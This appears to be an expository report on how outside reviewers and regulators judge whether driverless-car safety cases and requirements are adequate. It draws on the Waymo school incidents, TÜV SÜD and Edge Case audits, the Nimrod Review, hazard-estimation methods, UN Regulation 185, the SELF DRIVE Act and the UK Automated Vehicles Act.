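A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, though the car may have met all its requirements. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

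If the requirement was to do at least as well as that driver once the child appeared, the car seems to have met it easily. But the comparison takes the car's speed as given. If the car had been doing 15 mph and had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped just short of her. NHTSA is therefore investigating how Waymo intended its cars to behave near schools when children are arriving or leaving, as well as how this one braked.

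### Older counts of where failures begin

In 1993, Robyn Lutz published a study of 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. About half were safety-related. Among the safety-related errors that made the software do the wrong thing, 62% on Voyager and 79% on Galileo occurred because developers had not recognised or understood a requirement. Safety-related errors also commonly came from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft.

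"Out of Control", first published in 1995 by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, assigns a primary cause to each of 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. The primary cause was the specification in 15 incidents (44%), changes made after the system entered service in 7 (21%), design and implementation in 5, operation and maintenance in 5, and installation and commissioning in 2.

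The Health and Safety Executive warned that the sample was too small to apply the 44% to control systems in general, but people often cite it that way. With a random sample of 34 incidents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 62%. This sample was also not random, because it included only failures that had come to the regulator's attention.

Testing also affects which mistakes survive to cause accidents. Suppose a system starts with 90 programming errors and 10 missing requirements, all equally likely to cause an accident. If testing against the written requirements removes 80 of the programming errors and none of the missing requirements, half of the accidents will come from missing requirements, though these were a tenth of the original mistakes. Lutz's percentages may have a similar bias, because the errors she studied had survived earlier checks by programmers, although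 they had not caused accidents.

The categories are also partly a matter of judgement. Waymo's school bus fault could count as a specification error or as a change made after the system entered service. After almost any accident, somebody can write a requirement that would have prevented it, which makes missing requirements look more common and easier to spot than they were. This applies to the three cases above, which are well known partly because their explanations are so striking. A fairer test would have reviewers list the gaps they see in a developer's requirements before launch, then compare those lists with what later goes wrong. It would also count false alarms, meaning gaps that looked dangerous but never hurt anybody.

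## How an outside reviewer can examine adequacy

Reviewers looking for missing requirements before a launch need to be careful about what they read first. Someone who starts with the developer's hazard list will tend to check whether the requirements cover the items on it, and may never think of the hazards it leaves out.

### A review in six steps

Suppose a town council hires a reviewer before the car with the 40 km/h pedestrian requirement starts carrying passengers. The reviewer could proceed as follows.

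1. Obtain dated copies of the requirements, domain assumptions, hazard list and acceptance criterion, but read only the description of the car and its operating domain for now.
2. Search for hazards independently and write down the results.
3. Open the developer's list and compare the two.
4. Challenge each link from a hazard to a requirement.
5. Record each defeater, the developer's answer and whether the answer is good enough.
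6. Publish a conclusion and state its limits.

The reviewer needs dated copies of the developer's hazard list, because otherwise the developer could add a hazard after hearing about it from the reviewer. The reviewer can search for hazards independently using STPA or a similar method, but should also talk to people who know the streets, such as bus drivers, school staff and wheelchair users. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), written for people who review trials of self-driving vehicles in the UK, lists local facts that a reviewer may know better than the developer. These include where the schools are, when pupils arrive and leave, and which places have a record of accidents.

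A hazard that only the reviewer found may be a gap in the developer's analysis. The developer may also have left it out for a good reason, for example because the car never drives near the harbour, but should then be able to show a record of that decision. Hazards that only the developer found are useful too, because they show where the reviewer's own analysis is weak.

The reviewer can challenge a link with the SACE check, by assuming that the car does exactly what the requirement says and asking whether the harm could still happen. Suppose the hazard is a child crossing in front of a school bus, and the requirement is that the car stops for any school bus with its stop arm out. A car that stops for one second and then drives on meets the requirement but could still hit the child. The reviewer should also add up the harm the whole set of requirements would allow, like the 397 contacts calculated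 earlier, and compare the total with the acceptance criterion.

The published conclusion might read: "We examined the requirements for release 14 on the town's streets. We found six hazards missing from the developer's list, two of which no requirement covers. We did not test the car." The council could act on this much more easily than on a statement that the safety case is robust.

### What Zenzic and UL 4600 expect of a reviewer

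Zenzic, which coordinates a group of UK test sites, expects the reviewer to make only a high-level check that the argument is logical and has no clear gaps. The reviewer, who may be a landowner, an insurer or a highway authority with no expertise in the technology, then "accepts" the trial without certifying it as safe. The company may supply an abridged safety case.

This is reasonable for most of the trials Zenzic has in mind, in which a safety driver can take over. It would not be enough for a driverless service, and Zenzic excludes commercial deployment from its guidance. Zenzic also expects reviewers of more advanced trials to need specialist knowledge, which they can get by hiring experts.

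Zenzic wants reviewers to be independent where practicable, but also encourages them to help the developer early, for example by telling it about local schools. Early help is good for safety but makes the later comparison less informative, because a reviewer who has given the developer a list of hazards will find those hazards in the safety case. The council could avoid this problem by having one person advise the developer and another carry out the review.

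A developer needs both a self-assessment and an independent assessment to show conformance with UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. The current edition appears to be the third, which UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* dates to 17 March 2023.

In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, distinguishes self-assessment from independent assessment. In self-assessment, experts within the development team judge the technical substance. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and does not have to come from outside the company. But UL lists external and independent assessment among the subjects revised in the 2022 second edition, so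 a developer should check the current wording before relying on Koopman's answer.

If the division of work is still the same, the people who wrote the requirements also make the hardest judgements about whether they are adequate. An assessor can confirm that every hazard in the log has a requirement without checking whether the log itself is adequate. The standard contains lists of prompts to help with this, but its scope statement, reproduced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, calls the lists non-exhaustive and the standard's requirements necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. An assessor who works through the prompts therefore still needs to make an independent search.

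### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, describes two main ways to challenge an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the argument does not support the conclusion, which may still be true.

Suppose a developer claims that its list contains every foreseeable way the car could injure a cyclist. To support this claim, it reports that two teams searched separately and found the same hazards.

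- **Rebutting:** a passenger could open a door into a cyclist's path, and the list does not include this.
- **Undercutting:** both teams took their hazards from the same database of collisions between moving vehicles, so their agreement says little about anything outside it.

The developer can answer the rebutting defeater by adding the hazard and a requirement that doors stay locked while a cyclist is approaching. The undercutting defeater would remain, because a search that missed car doors may have missed other hazards. To answer it, the developer would have to search again using different sources. Some writers add a third kind, the undermining defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence itself, such as the discovery that one team had copied the other's list.

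An answer to a defeater can itself be weak. In an example from SCSC, the claim is that a developer has identified all threats to a system. One objection is that a structured brainstorm is a poor way to find threats, and the answer is that standards recommend brainstorms. That is a reason to use one, but it does not show that this brainstorm found every threat. Another objection is that somebody has found a threat missing from the register, and the answer is that the threat is unrealistic where the system operates. This answer is better if the evidence about the environment is sound, but the claim should then be limited to all realistic threats.

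Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have been developing since 2020, makes defeaters central to the safety case. Its standard is "indefeasible" justification, meaning the developer has searched for defeaters so thoroughly that no credible new information would change the decision. The developer records each defeater in the case beside the claim or step it would undermine, then investigates it. If the defeater is wrong, the developer adds the argument and evidence that refute it. If it is right, the developer changes the system or the argument, or explains why the remaining doubt is small enough to accept.

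In the cyclist example, the car door would lead to a new requirement and the shared database to a new search. Both defeaters would stay on record, so a later reviewer could check the answers without thinking of the objections again.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to ask whether a piece of evidence would be any less likely if the claim were false. A test set without wheelchairs fails this check, because a car that hits every wheelchair user would be just as likely to pass the tests as one that avoids them.

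Indefeasibility is hard to check because nobody can prove that a search for objections is finished. A developer could also fill the record with weak defeaters and refute them all. A reviewer should therefore add their own defeaters and examine how the developer handles them. SCSC called this style of argument relatively immature in 2021 and noted a lack of public examples from real projects.

### Estimating how many hazards both searches missed

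A reviewer can also use the overlap between two independent hazard lists to estimate roughly how many hazards are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the developer lists 40 hazards, the reviewer lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The reviewer has found 24 of the developer's 40, or 60%. If the reviewer was just as likely to find the hazards that the developer missed, then the reviewer's 30 hazards are also about 60% of the total, which must be about 50. In general, if the lists have n₁ and n₂ hazards and share m of them, the estimated total is:

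N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 46 different hazards (40 + 30 − 24) and the estimated total is about 50, so about four are still unknown. Chance alone gives that estimate a margin of error of roughly five either way, although the total can't be below 46.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose there are another 20 hazards that neither side could have found, because both relied on crash reports and these hazards have not caused a crash yet. The lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 70, with 24 unknown hazards instead of four.

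The estimate can be far too low when some hazards are harder to find than others, even if both sides could have found every hazard. Suppose there are 40 obvious hazards, which each side has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 obscure ones, which each side has a 10% chance of finding. Each side finds 40 on average, and about 33 of those are the same, nearly all of them obvious. The formula gives a total of about 49, but there are 80.

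People who work separately can make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program from the same specification, then ran each version on a million tests. Different versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. In 2000, Lionel Briand and colleagues tried several variants of the two-list method on software inspections and compared the estimates with the number of known defects. With too few inspectors, no variant was accurate enough, and some estimates were much too low.

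The formula can also overestimate the total. If the developer concentrates on sensors and the reviewer on roads, their lists may share only 10 hazards, and the formula gives a total of 120. The result also depends on what counts as the same hazard, such as whether "hits a pedestrian" on one list matches "hits a child who runs out from behind a van" on the other. If a stricter reader finds 20 matches instead of 24, the estimate rises to 60, and if a more generous reader finds 28, it falls to 43.

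The council should therefore treat a high estimate as a reason to keep looking. A low estimate does not prove that the search is finished, because even four unknown hazards could be too many if one of them is likely to kill somebody.

### Levels of access

A developer can give a reviewer anything from a public summary to a car to test.

| Access | What the reviewer can conclude | What the reviewer still cannot tell |
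|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Whether the developer has left out a whole subject, such as remote assistance | Whether unpublished thresholds are strict enough |
| Confidential documents | Whether the requirements cover the hazards, and how much harm they would still allow | Whether staff do what the documents describe |
| On-site inspection | Whether staff follow the procedures during the visit | How the car behaves in situations that do not arise |
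| The reviewer's own tests | How the car behaves in the scenarios tested | How often it fails in service, without a very large number of tests |

Confidential documents are the most important evidence for examining adequacy, because they contain the requirements and the reasons for them. Tests are better at revealing errors in those documents. For example, if the hazard analysis assumes that the car can detect a child just in front of its bonnet, a reviewer can test this with a child-sized dummy.

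A trial in Berlin in 2026 showed how reviewers can run their own tests. A research car from the Technical University of Munich drove the same route through the city three times, and three teams of TÜV examiners rated its driving independently, according to TÜV-Verband's *Meilenstein autonomer Mobilität*. The trial was meant to try out the method, not to approve the car. Using three teams helps because disagreement between them shows how much the verdict depends on the examiner. But three drives reveal little about rare mistakes. A car that does something dangerous on one in three such drives would still have about a 30% chance of completing all three without incident.

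Developers can protect trade secrets without hiding their requirements. The reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement and read the documents in the developer's offices without making copies. The developer can usually withhold its source code, trained networks and most of its training data, because a review of adequacy mainly concerns what the car must do. Competitors can already observe much of that on the street, for example by using a camera to measure how much room a car leaves when it passes a cyclist.

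The reviewer can also write test scenarios and watch the developer run them, so the software never leaves the developer's premises. Keeping some scenarios secret until the day of the test stops engineers from preparing the car for them. To guard against later changes to the confidential documents, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of each one, which is a short code computed from the file. The hash almost certainly changes if anybody alters the file, and it reveals nothing useful about the contents.

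The agreement should let the reviewer publish an unfavourable conclusion. The developer could ask to remove particular secrets from the report, but should not be able to veto its conclusion. UL 4600 does not require this. As Koopman explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the developer does not have to disclose any technical information to the public, and an assessment report states how far the developer conforms to the standard without giving the contents of the safety case.

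### What auditors of driving developers have examined

Several developers of automated driving systems have hired outside reviewers, most often TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. Most of these reviews examined how a company manages safety or builds its safety case, rather than whether its requirements are adequate.

TÜV SÜD audited the safety management systems (procedures for dealing with safety) of Aurora in 2024 and Mobileye in 2026. It compared Aurora's system with an industry best practice and Mobileye's with an EU regulation, as S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system* reports. Einride, which operates driverless electric trucks, has announced a similar review, according to CCJ's *Einride taps TÜV SÜD to validate autonomous EV truck safety processes* (2026).

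TÜV SÜD assessed truck developer Gatik's approach to its safety case and to functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. FreightWaves' *Third-party validation* reports that Gatik promised to publish the findings of both TÜV SÜD and Edge Case Research. Full findings would be much more useful than an announcement, because readers could see what the reviewers had criticised.

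TÜV SÜD first reviewed Waymo's work with emergency services (Waymo, 2024), then audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read the policies for creating claims, finding evidence and managing the safety case, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. They also spent several days on site observing remote assistance. They concluded that the safety case programme followed an industry best practice and met the international standard ISO 15026-2, and that remote assistance followed another industry best practice. Waymo's 2025 announcement does not mention a public report or any weakness the auditors found.

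Waymo published that announcement in November 2025, while it was still fixing its school bus fault and two months before a remote worker's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus in Austin. Neither event shows that TÜV SÜD did its job badly. A company can manage its safety case well and still rank two driving rules wrongly, and well-trained staff still make mistakes. But an auditor checking adequacy would have had to ask what the car does when the remote worker is wrong. Waymo states that its cars do not rely solely on what remote workers tell them, yet the car in Austin passed the bus after receiving a wrong answer.

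Aurora's second outside review examined the safety case more directly than the first. Edge Case spent three months in 2026 examining the structure of the whole case and a sample of claims that it chose itself. It found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". The press release omits how many claims Edge Case sampled and whether any failed.

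How much a reviewer can conclude from a random sample of claims depends on its size. Suppose a safety case has 400 claims, and a reviewer picks 40 at random and finds good evidence for all of them. The reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 28 of the 400 lack good evidence. A reviewer who deliberately picks the most important claims may learn more, but can't generalise to the rest in the same way. No sample of existing claims, however large, can include a claim that the developer forgot to make.

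Aurora paid for the review, and its chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora said he had no part in selecting the project or influencing the findings, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*. That may well be true, but the reviewers still knew that one of their directors ran the company they were examining. Edge Case had also reviewed Uber's framework, which Aurora's is derived from, so it probably had some preconceptions about the structure.

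### Whether reviewers find the flaws

There is little evidence about how well any of this works. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, although they work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method. They found that the main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own work. Reports of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

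Critics have suggested that money spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere, for example on stricter and more detailed standards. Habli and his co-authors accept this as a credible rival view, but point out that weak evidence for safety cases does not show that they fail. Evidence is hard to gather because few real cases are public, and no company will develop the same system twice, with and without a safety case, to see which version is safer.

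There is better evidence that flaws survive in finished arguments. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a list of common fallacies, based partly on a survey of real safety arguments. The list included circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence. This suggests that earlier readers had missed such flaws or let them pass, but it doesn't show how many others they had caught.

The best-known failure of review concerns a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. BAE Systems had already prepared a safety case for the aircraft, and Haddon-Cave found that a careful one would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

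BAE Systems left about 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading or otherwise checking BAE's reports. A reviewer could have found this problem just by counting the open hazards. Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

This accident shows that giving an independent adviser a formal role guarantees very little. It is a single case that received attention because it went badly wrong, so it can't show how often reviews fail.

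Researchers could measure directly how well reviewers find missing hazards, without waiting for accidents. They could take a real safety case, remove ten hazards and their requirements, and give it to two groups of reviewers. One group would search for hazards before reading the case, and the other would read the case first. If the first group found seven of the ten on average and the second only four, that would be good evidence for searching first. The experiment would not show whether safety cases make vehicles safer, but it would test how well reviewers catch omissions, which is one of the mechanisms by which safety cases are supposed to work. Habli and colleagues want research on those mechanisms.

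### When reviewers follow the developer's framing

Critics object that a safety case biases reviewers towards the developer's conclusion. The case starts with the claim that the system is safe, and the rest is there to support it. A reviewer who works down from that claim may ask whether each piece of evidence is good enough, but is less likely to ask what someone trying to prove the system unsafe would have included. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases "tend also to give the answer that the customer or designer wants". According to SCSC, Leveson argued that certification should try to show that a system is unsafe.

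One remedy is a counter-case, in which someone argues that the system is unsafe and the decision-maker reads both sides. SCSC compares this to a trial with a prosecution and a defence. It also proposes a version that covers the system's safe and unsafe characteristics in a single document. It warns that looking only for faults would replace one bias with another.

A separate counter-case is probably more reliable than a balanced document, because a developer's staff will find it hard to attack their own work as vigorously as they defend it. But someone whose job is to argue that a car is unsafe will always find something to criticize, even in a very good car. The decision-maker therefore needs to know how often each alleged hazard would hurt people, not just how many hazards there are in the counter-case.

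Payment is a more basic problem, since a reviewer whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the developer happy. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a solution for pollution audits through a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories chose and paid often recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

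The experiment changed several things at once, so the central fund may not account for all of the improvement. Checking a reading from a chimney is also easier than checking a judgement about missing hazards. Still, a similar arrangement for driverless cars would be simple enough to try. Developers could pay a fee into a fund, and a public body could choose the reviewers. Customers can also commission reviews. In 2022, the Canadian grocer Loblaw had outside experts spend three months assessing Gatik, whose trucks it was using, according to FreightWaves. Loblaw wanted the deliveries, so it was not neutral, but it also had good reason to find any danger before its goods were involved in a crash.

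Independent reviewers are not much use if they don't understand the system. Habli and his co-authors cite earlier work on an imbalance in skills between developers and assessors. Rules could require a review team to include people who understand machine learning, statistics, human behaviour and the local roads, and to publish its members' qualifications. These rules would make it harder to find independent reviewers, because many of the people who know most about driverless cars have worked for the companies that build them. A town council could let those specialists advise on technical questions but have someone with no ties to the developer lead the review and sign the conclusion.

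## What vehicle regulation requires a safety case to state

An outside reviewer can publish an unfavourable conclusion about a driverless car, but only a regulator with legal power over the manufacturer can keep the car off the road. How much the regulator can do with a safety case depends on who sets the top-level requirement, who sets the thresholds, who sees the case and who may reject it as inadequate.

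| Rules | Top-level requirement | Who sets the thresholds | Who sees the safety case | Who may reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Mostly the manufacturer | The authority that grants approval | That authority, before sale |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | The same | Mostly the manufacturer, unless a country adds its own | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
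| US SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced | No unreasonable risk | The manufacturer, unless the regulator later sets some | The regulator, if it asks | Nobody before sale |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers | Ministers, as far as they choose to | The government | The Secretary of State |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No unreasonable risk | The EU for prescribed tests, mostly the manufacturer for the rest | A national approval authority | That authority, before sale |

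### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that write such texts into their national rules.

According to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users.

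The manufacturer must write a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The case must also address the operating domain. Proposed guidance covers how the domain's conditions depend on each other. For example, a car might be able to drive in heavy rain or at 110 km/h, but not both at once.

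The texts set few numerical requirements that the authority can hold the manufacturer to. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

The manufacturer's safety management system must cover the driving system's full life cycle and pass an audit, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. As with TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo and Aurora, a good result is weak evidence that the requirements are adequate.

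Assessors can also run confirmatory tests. The European Commission proposed guidance that would let them choose scenarios based on the claims in the safety case, and test inside, at the edge of, or outside the operating domain (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Testing outside it could show whether a car that isn't designed for snow detects when it starts snowing.

### Which competent and careful driver?

Comparing a car with a competent and careful driver requires choosing a reaction time for that driver. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, includes a model driver with fixed values, such as a delay of 0.75 seconds between perceiving a danger and braking.

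Under Regulation 185, the manufacturer chooses the standard. Under proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it should explain how it determines and applies that standard, taking account of national differences. It may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, with no presumption that any approach is better.

The choice could change the verdict on a case like the child in Santa Monica. The car did better than Waymo's model driver, which started from the same speed. But the same car could fail if the manufacturer instead used a behaviour-based approach and listed what a careful driver does near a school, including slowing down beside double-parked cars.

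"Unreasonable risk" is no easier to measure. SAE, an engineering society, proposed guidance under which a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it an unreasonable risk in the declared operating domain. Frequency and severity are the right things to consider, but the definition is circular, so a manufacturer and an authority who disagreed about a particular fault could both cite it.

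The guidance document explains the rules and suggests how to provide evidence for them, but adds no obligations. An authority can use it to ask for a better explanation of the reference driver, but can't treat it as a binding limit. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, submitted a version dated 13 November 2026 to the forum's session later that month.

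### Requirements with no assessment

Sections 6 and 7 of Regulation 185 contain requirements, and section 8 contains provisions for assessing them. In a paper of 30 September 2026 (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), the United Kingdom pointed out a problem that bears directly on satisfaction: some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement.

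If a requirement has no assessment provision, two authorities could check it in different ways, or one might not check it. A manufacturer that does badly on an assessment provision with no requirement behind it can reply that it has broken no rule. A traceability matrix would show both faults. The UK asked whether to align section 8 with the rest, simplify it, remove it or merge it into other sections.

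The drafting group's list for future work still includes other gaps, such as remote assistance, which the original texts do not address. The UK has suggested considering requirements for what a car does when it doesn't get the remote support it expects. Those requirements would be useful, but they would not cover the school bus violation in Austin on 12 January, when remote assistance gave the car a wrong answer.

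Whether a requirement to protect "other road users" covers a dog depends on the definition of that term. The draft already listed animal behaviours in an annex, and an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition as well. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group agreed to look at the proposal further.

### Approval before sale, or certification by the manufacturer

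Under type approval, a manufacturer must get a government authority's approval before it sells a vehicle. Regulation 185 works this way, and other countries that apply it recognise the approval. In reply to a question from Switzerland, the UK's representative explained that the regulation's provisions on the competence of authorities apply only to the authority that grants an approval, not to those that recognise it. If that authority assesses a vehicle poorly, inadequate vehicles could therefore be sold in several countries.

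Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice dated 30 July gives the countries concerned six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. In June, UN News had reported that the wait would be "roughly one month".

The global technical regulation has no approval procedure of its own. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that has signed the relevant agreement should start the process of adopting some or all of the regulation, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't. China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft but with more detailed provisions, so the thresholds may differ between countries that start from the same text.

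American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA sets standards but does not approve models before sale. It can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. Self-certification works well for something like a stopping distance, because NHTSA can buy a car and repeat the measurement, but less well for a safety case, because nobody can check an argument about adequacy that way.

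### What the SELF DRIVE Act would require

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 5 February 2026. Under the bill, a manufacturer would have to develop a safety case before selling an automated driving system. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system presents no unreasonable risk of accidents, death or injury.

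The bill is fairly specific about what a safety case must contain. A manufacturer would have to describe the hardware and software, the whole operating domain, every hazard analysis and how the vehicle responds to potential crashes. Uber reportedly had no formal safety plan for its test cars in 2018, so it would have had to do much more work to meet such a rule. But several phrases in the bill leave the most important questions open.

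| Wording | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|
| "the acceptance criteria used by the manufacturer" | Whether the criteria are strict enough |
| "respond appropriately to any vulnerable road user" | Which responses are appropriate, and how often the car must get them right |
| "can comply with any applicable State or local traffic law" | How often it does comply |
| "upon request" | Whether anyone outside the company reads the case before sale |

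The bill does not require a developer to justify its criterion, set it before testing or disclose any earlier one. The developer of the car that hits 397 pedestrians in a million encounters could therefore start with a criterion of 300, raise it to 500 after seeing the result, and truthfully report 500 as the criterion it used.

A system can meet the bill's competencies and still pass school buses it should stop for. One competency requires only that the system can "detect and respond to" objects and events, including school buses. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January had detected and responded to the bus, since it first stopped and asked for help. The traffic law competency is closer to what people want, but it requires only that a system "can" comply, and a car that stops for 99 buses out of 100 has shown that it can.

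The bill also has a traceability fault. It requires the safety case to explain how the vehicle meets each competency "listed in paragraph (5)", but the competencies are in paragraph (4), and paragraph (5) is about a report to Congress. A court would probably read the bill as the drafters intended, but a reviewer should look for broken links like this in a safety case.

The bill would allow NHTSA to fill many of these gaps by defining the competencies and setting objective requirements for the contents of a safety case. For example, NHTSA could specify the highest acceptable rate of contact with pedestrians who give at least 2.5 seconds of warning. But the bill requires NHTSA only to issue a standard by 30 September 2027 that obliges manufacturers to complete a safety case for each "ADS version" and hand it over on request. The bill also doesn't define a version, so a manufacturer might treat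 an update like Waymo's August 2025 release as part of the previous version.

The bill also does not specify what happens if NHTSA reads a case and finds it inadequate. NHTSA could seek a penalty if the manufacturer had no safety case or had left out a required part. It could perhaps argue that a weak case does not "support" the manufacturer's conclusion, but the bill provides no test for this. NHTSA would keep its power to investigate defects, which it has so far used on driverless cars mainly after something has gone wrong.

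States would not be able to ban the sale of a vehicle whose manufacturer had developed the required safety case. They would keep control of traffic laws, registration and insurance, and injured people could still sue. It is unclear whether suspending a permit, as California did with Cruise, would count as a ban.

The bill would require manufacturers to report serious crashes and, for five years, the miles their vehicles drive each quarter. NHTSA would publish the data, subject to confidentiality rules, so researchers could calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. The bill has no similar provision for publishing safety cases.

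### Support, opposition and progress in Congress

Latta argues that the country has no federal framework for a fast-advancing technology. Tesla and Honda praised the bill for offering one national framework, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. Their concern is reasonable, since crossing a state line does not change how dangerous a car is.

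Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation, a think tank that generally favours less regulation, gives a better argument for safety cases. Discussing a similar bill on trucks, he told Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) that there is no agreement yet on an appropriate performance standard or how to test it. If he is right, a threshold Congress set now might be a bad one. That would justify letting manufacturers propose the thresholds, but not letting them sell cars before anyone else has examined those thresholds.

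In *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*, Brooks (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about a draft of the bill, including what he called a "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship of the bill and voted against it, though she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan framework, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Other objections concerned the loss of state powers and insufficient data. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that unions have also resisted the bill.

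A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Coyle (2026) reports in *Review HR 7390 Introduced* that members offered and withdrew three amendments. Some news reports attributed the vote to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, but BillSponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* attributes it to the subcommittee. Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the subcommittee, proposed a substitute that would replace the bill's entire text but keep its six section headings. In mid-August, PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the bill as in committee.

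The truck bill, a large transport funding bill called the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), has much broader support. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee passed it by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers use a safety case to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*, reported in July that the full House would not consider the bill until after its August recess.

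"At least as safe as a human-driven truck" is easier to test than "no unreasonable risk", once someone has chosen which drivers, trucks and roads to compare with. Manufacturers would certify their own compliance, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. The department could specify the comparison in its standard, or let each manufacturer choose one that favors its own trucks.

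Federal rules could also change without either bill. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and plans to accept comments until the end of July 2027. A manufacturer could ignore voluntary guidance, but a binding rule on school buses might have more effect than the bill's competencies.

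### Britain's statement of safety principles

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act defines travelling "safely" as travelling to an acceptably safe standard, but that definition alone does not specify the acceptance criterion.

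The Act requires the Secretary of State to publish a statement of safety principles and take it into account when assessing vehicles. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall than they would otherwise be. The standard Parliament chose did not win a majority in the Law Commission's consultation, but neither did any of the alternatives.

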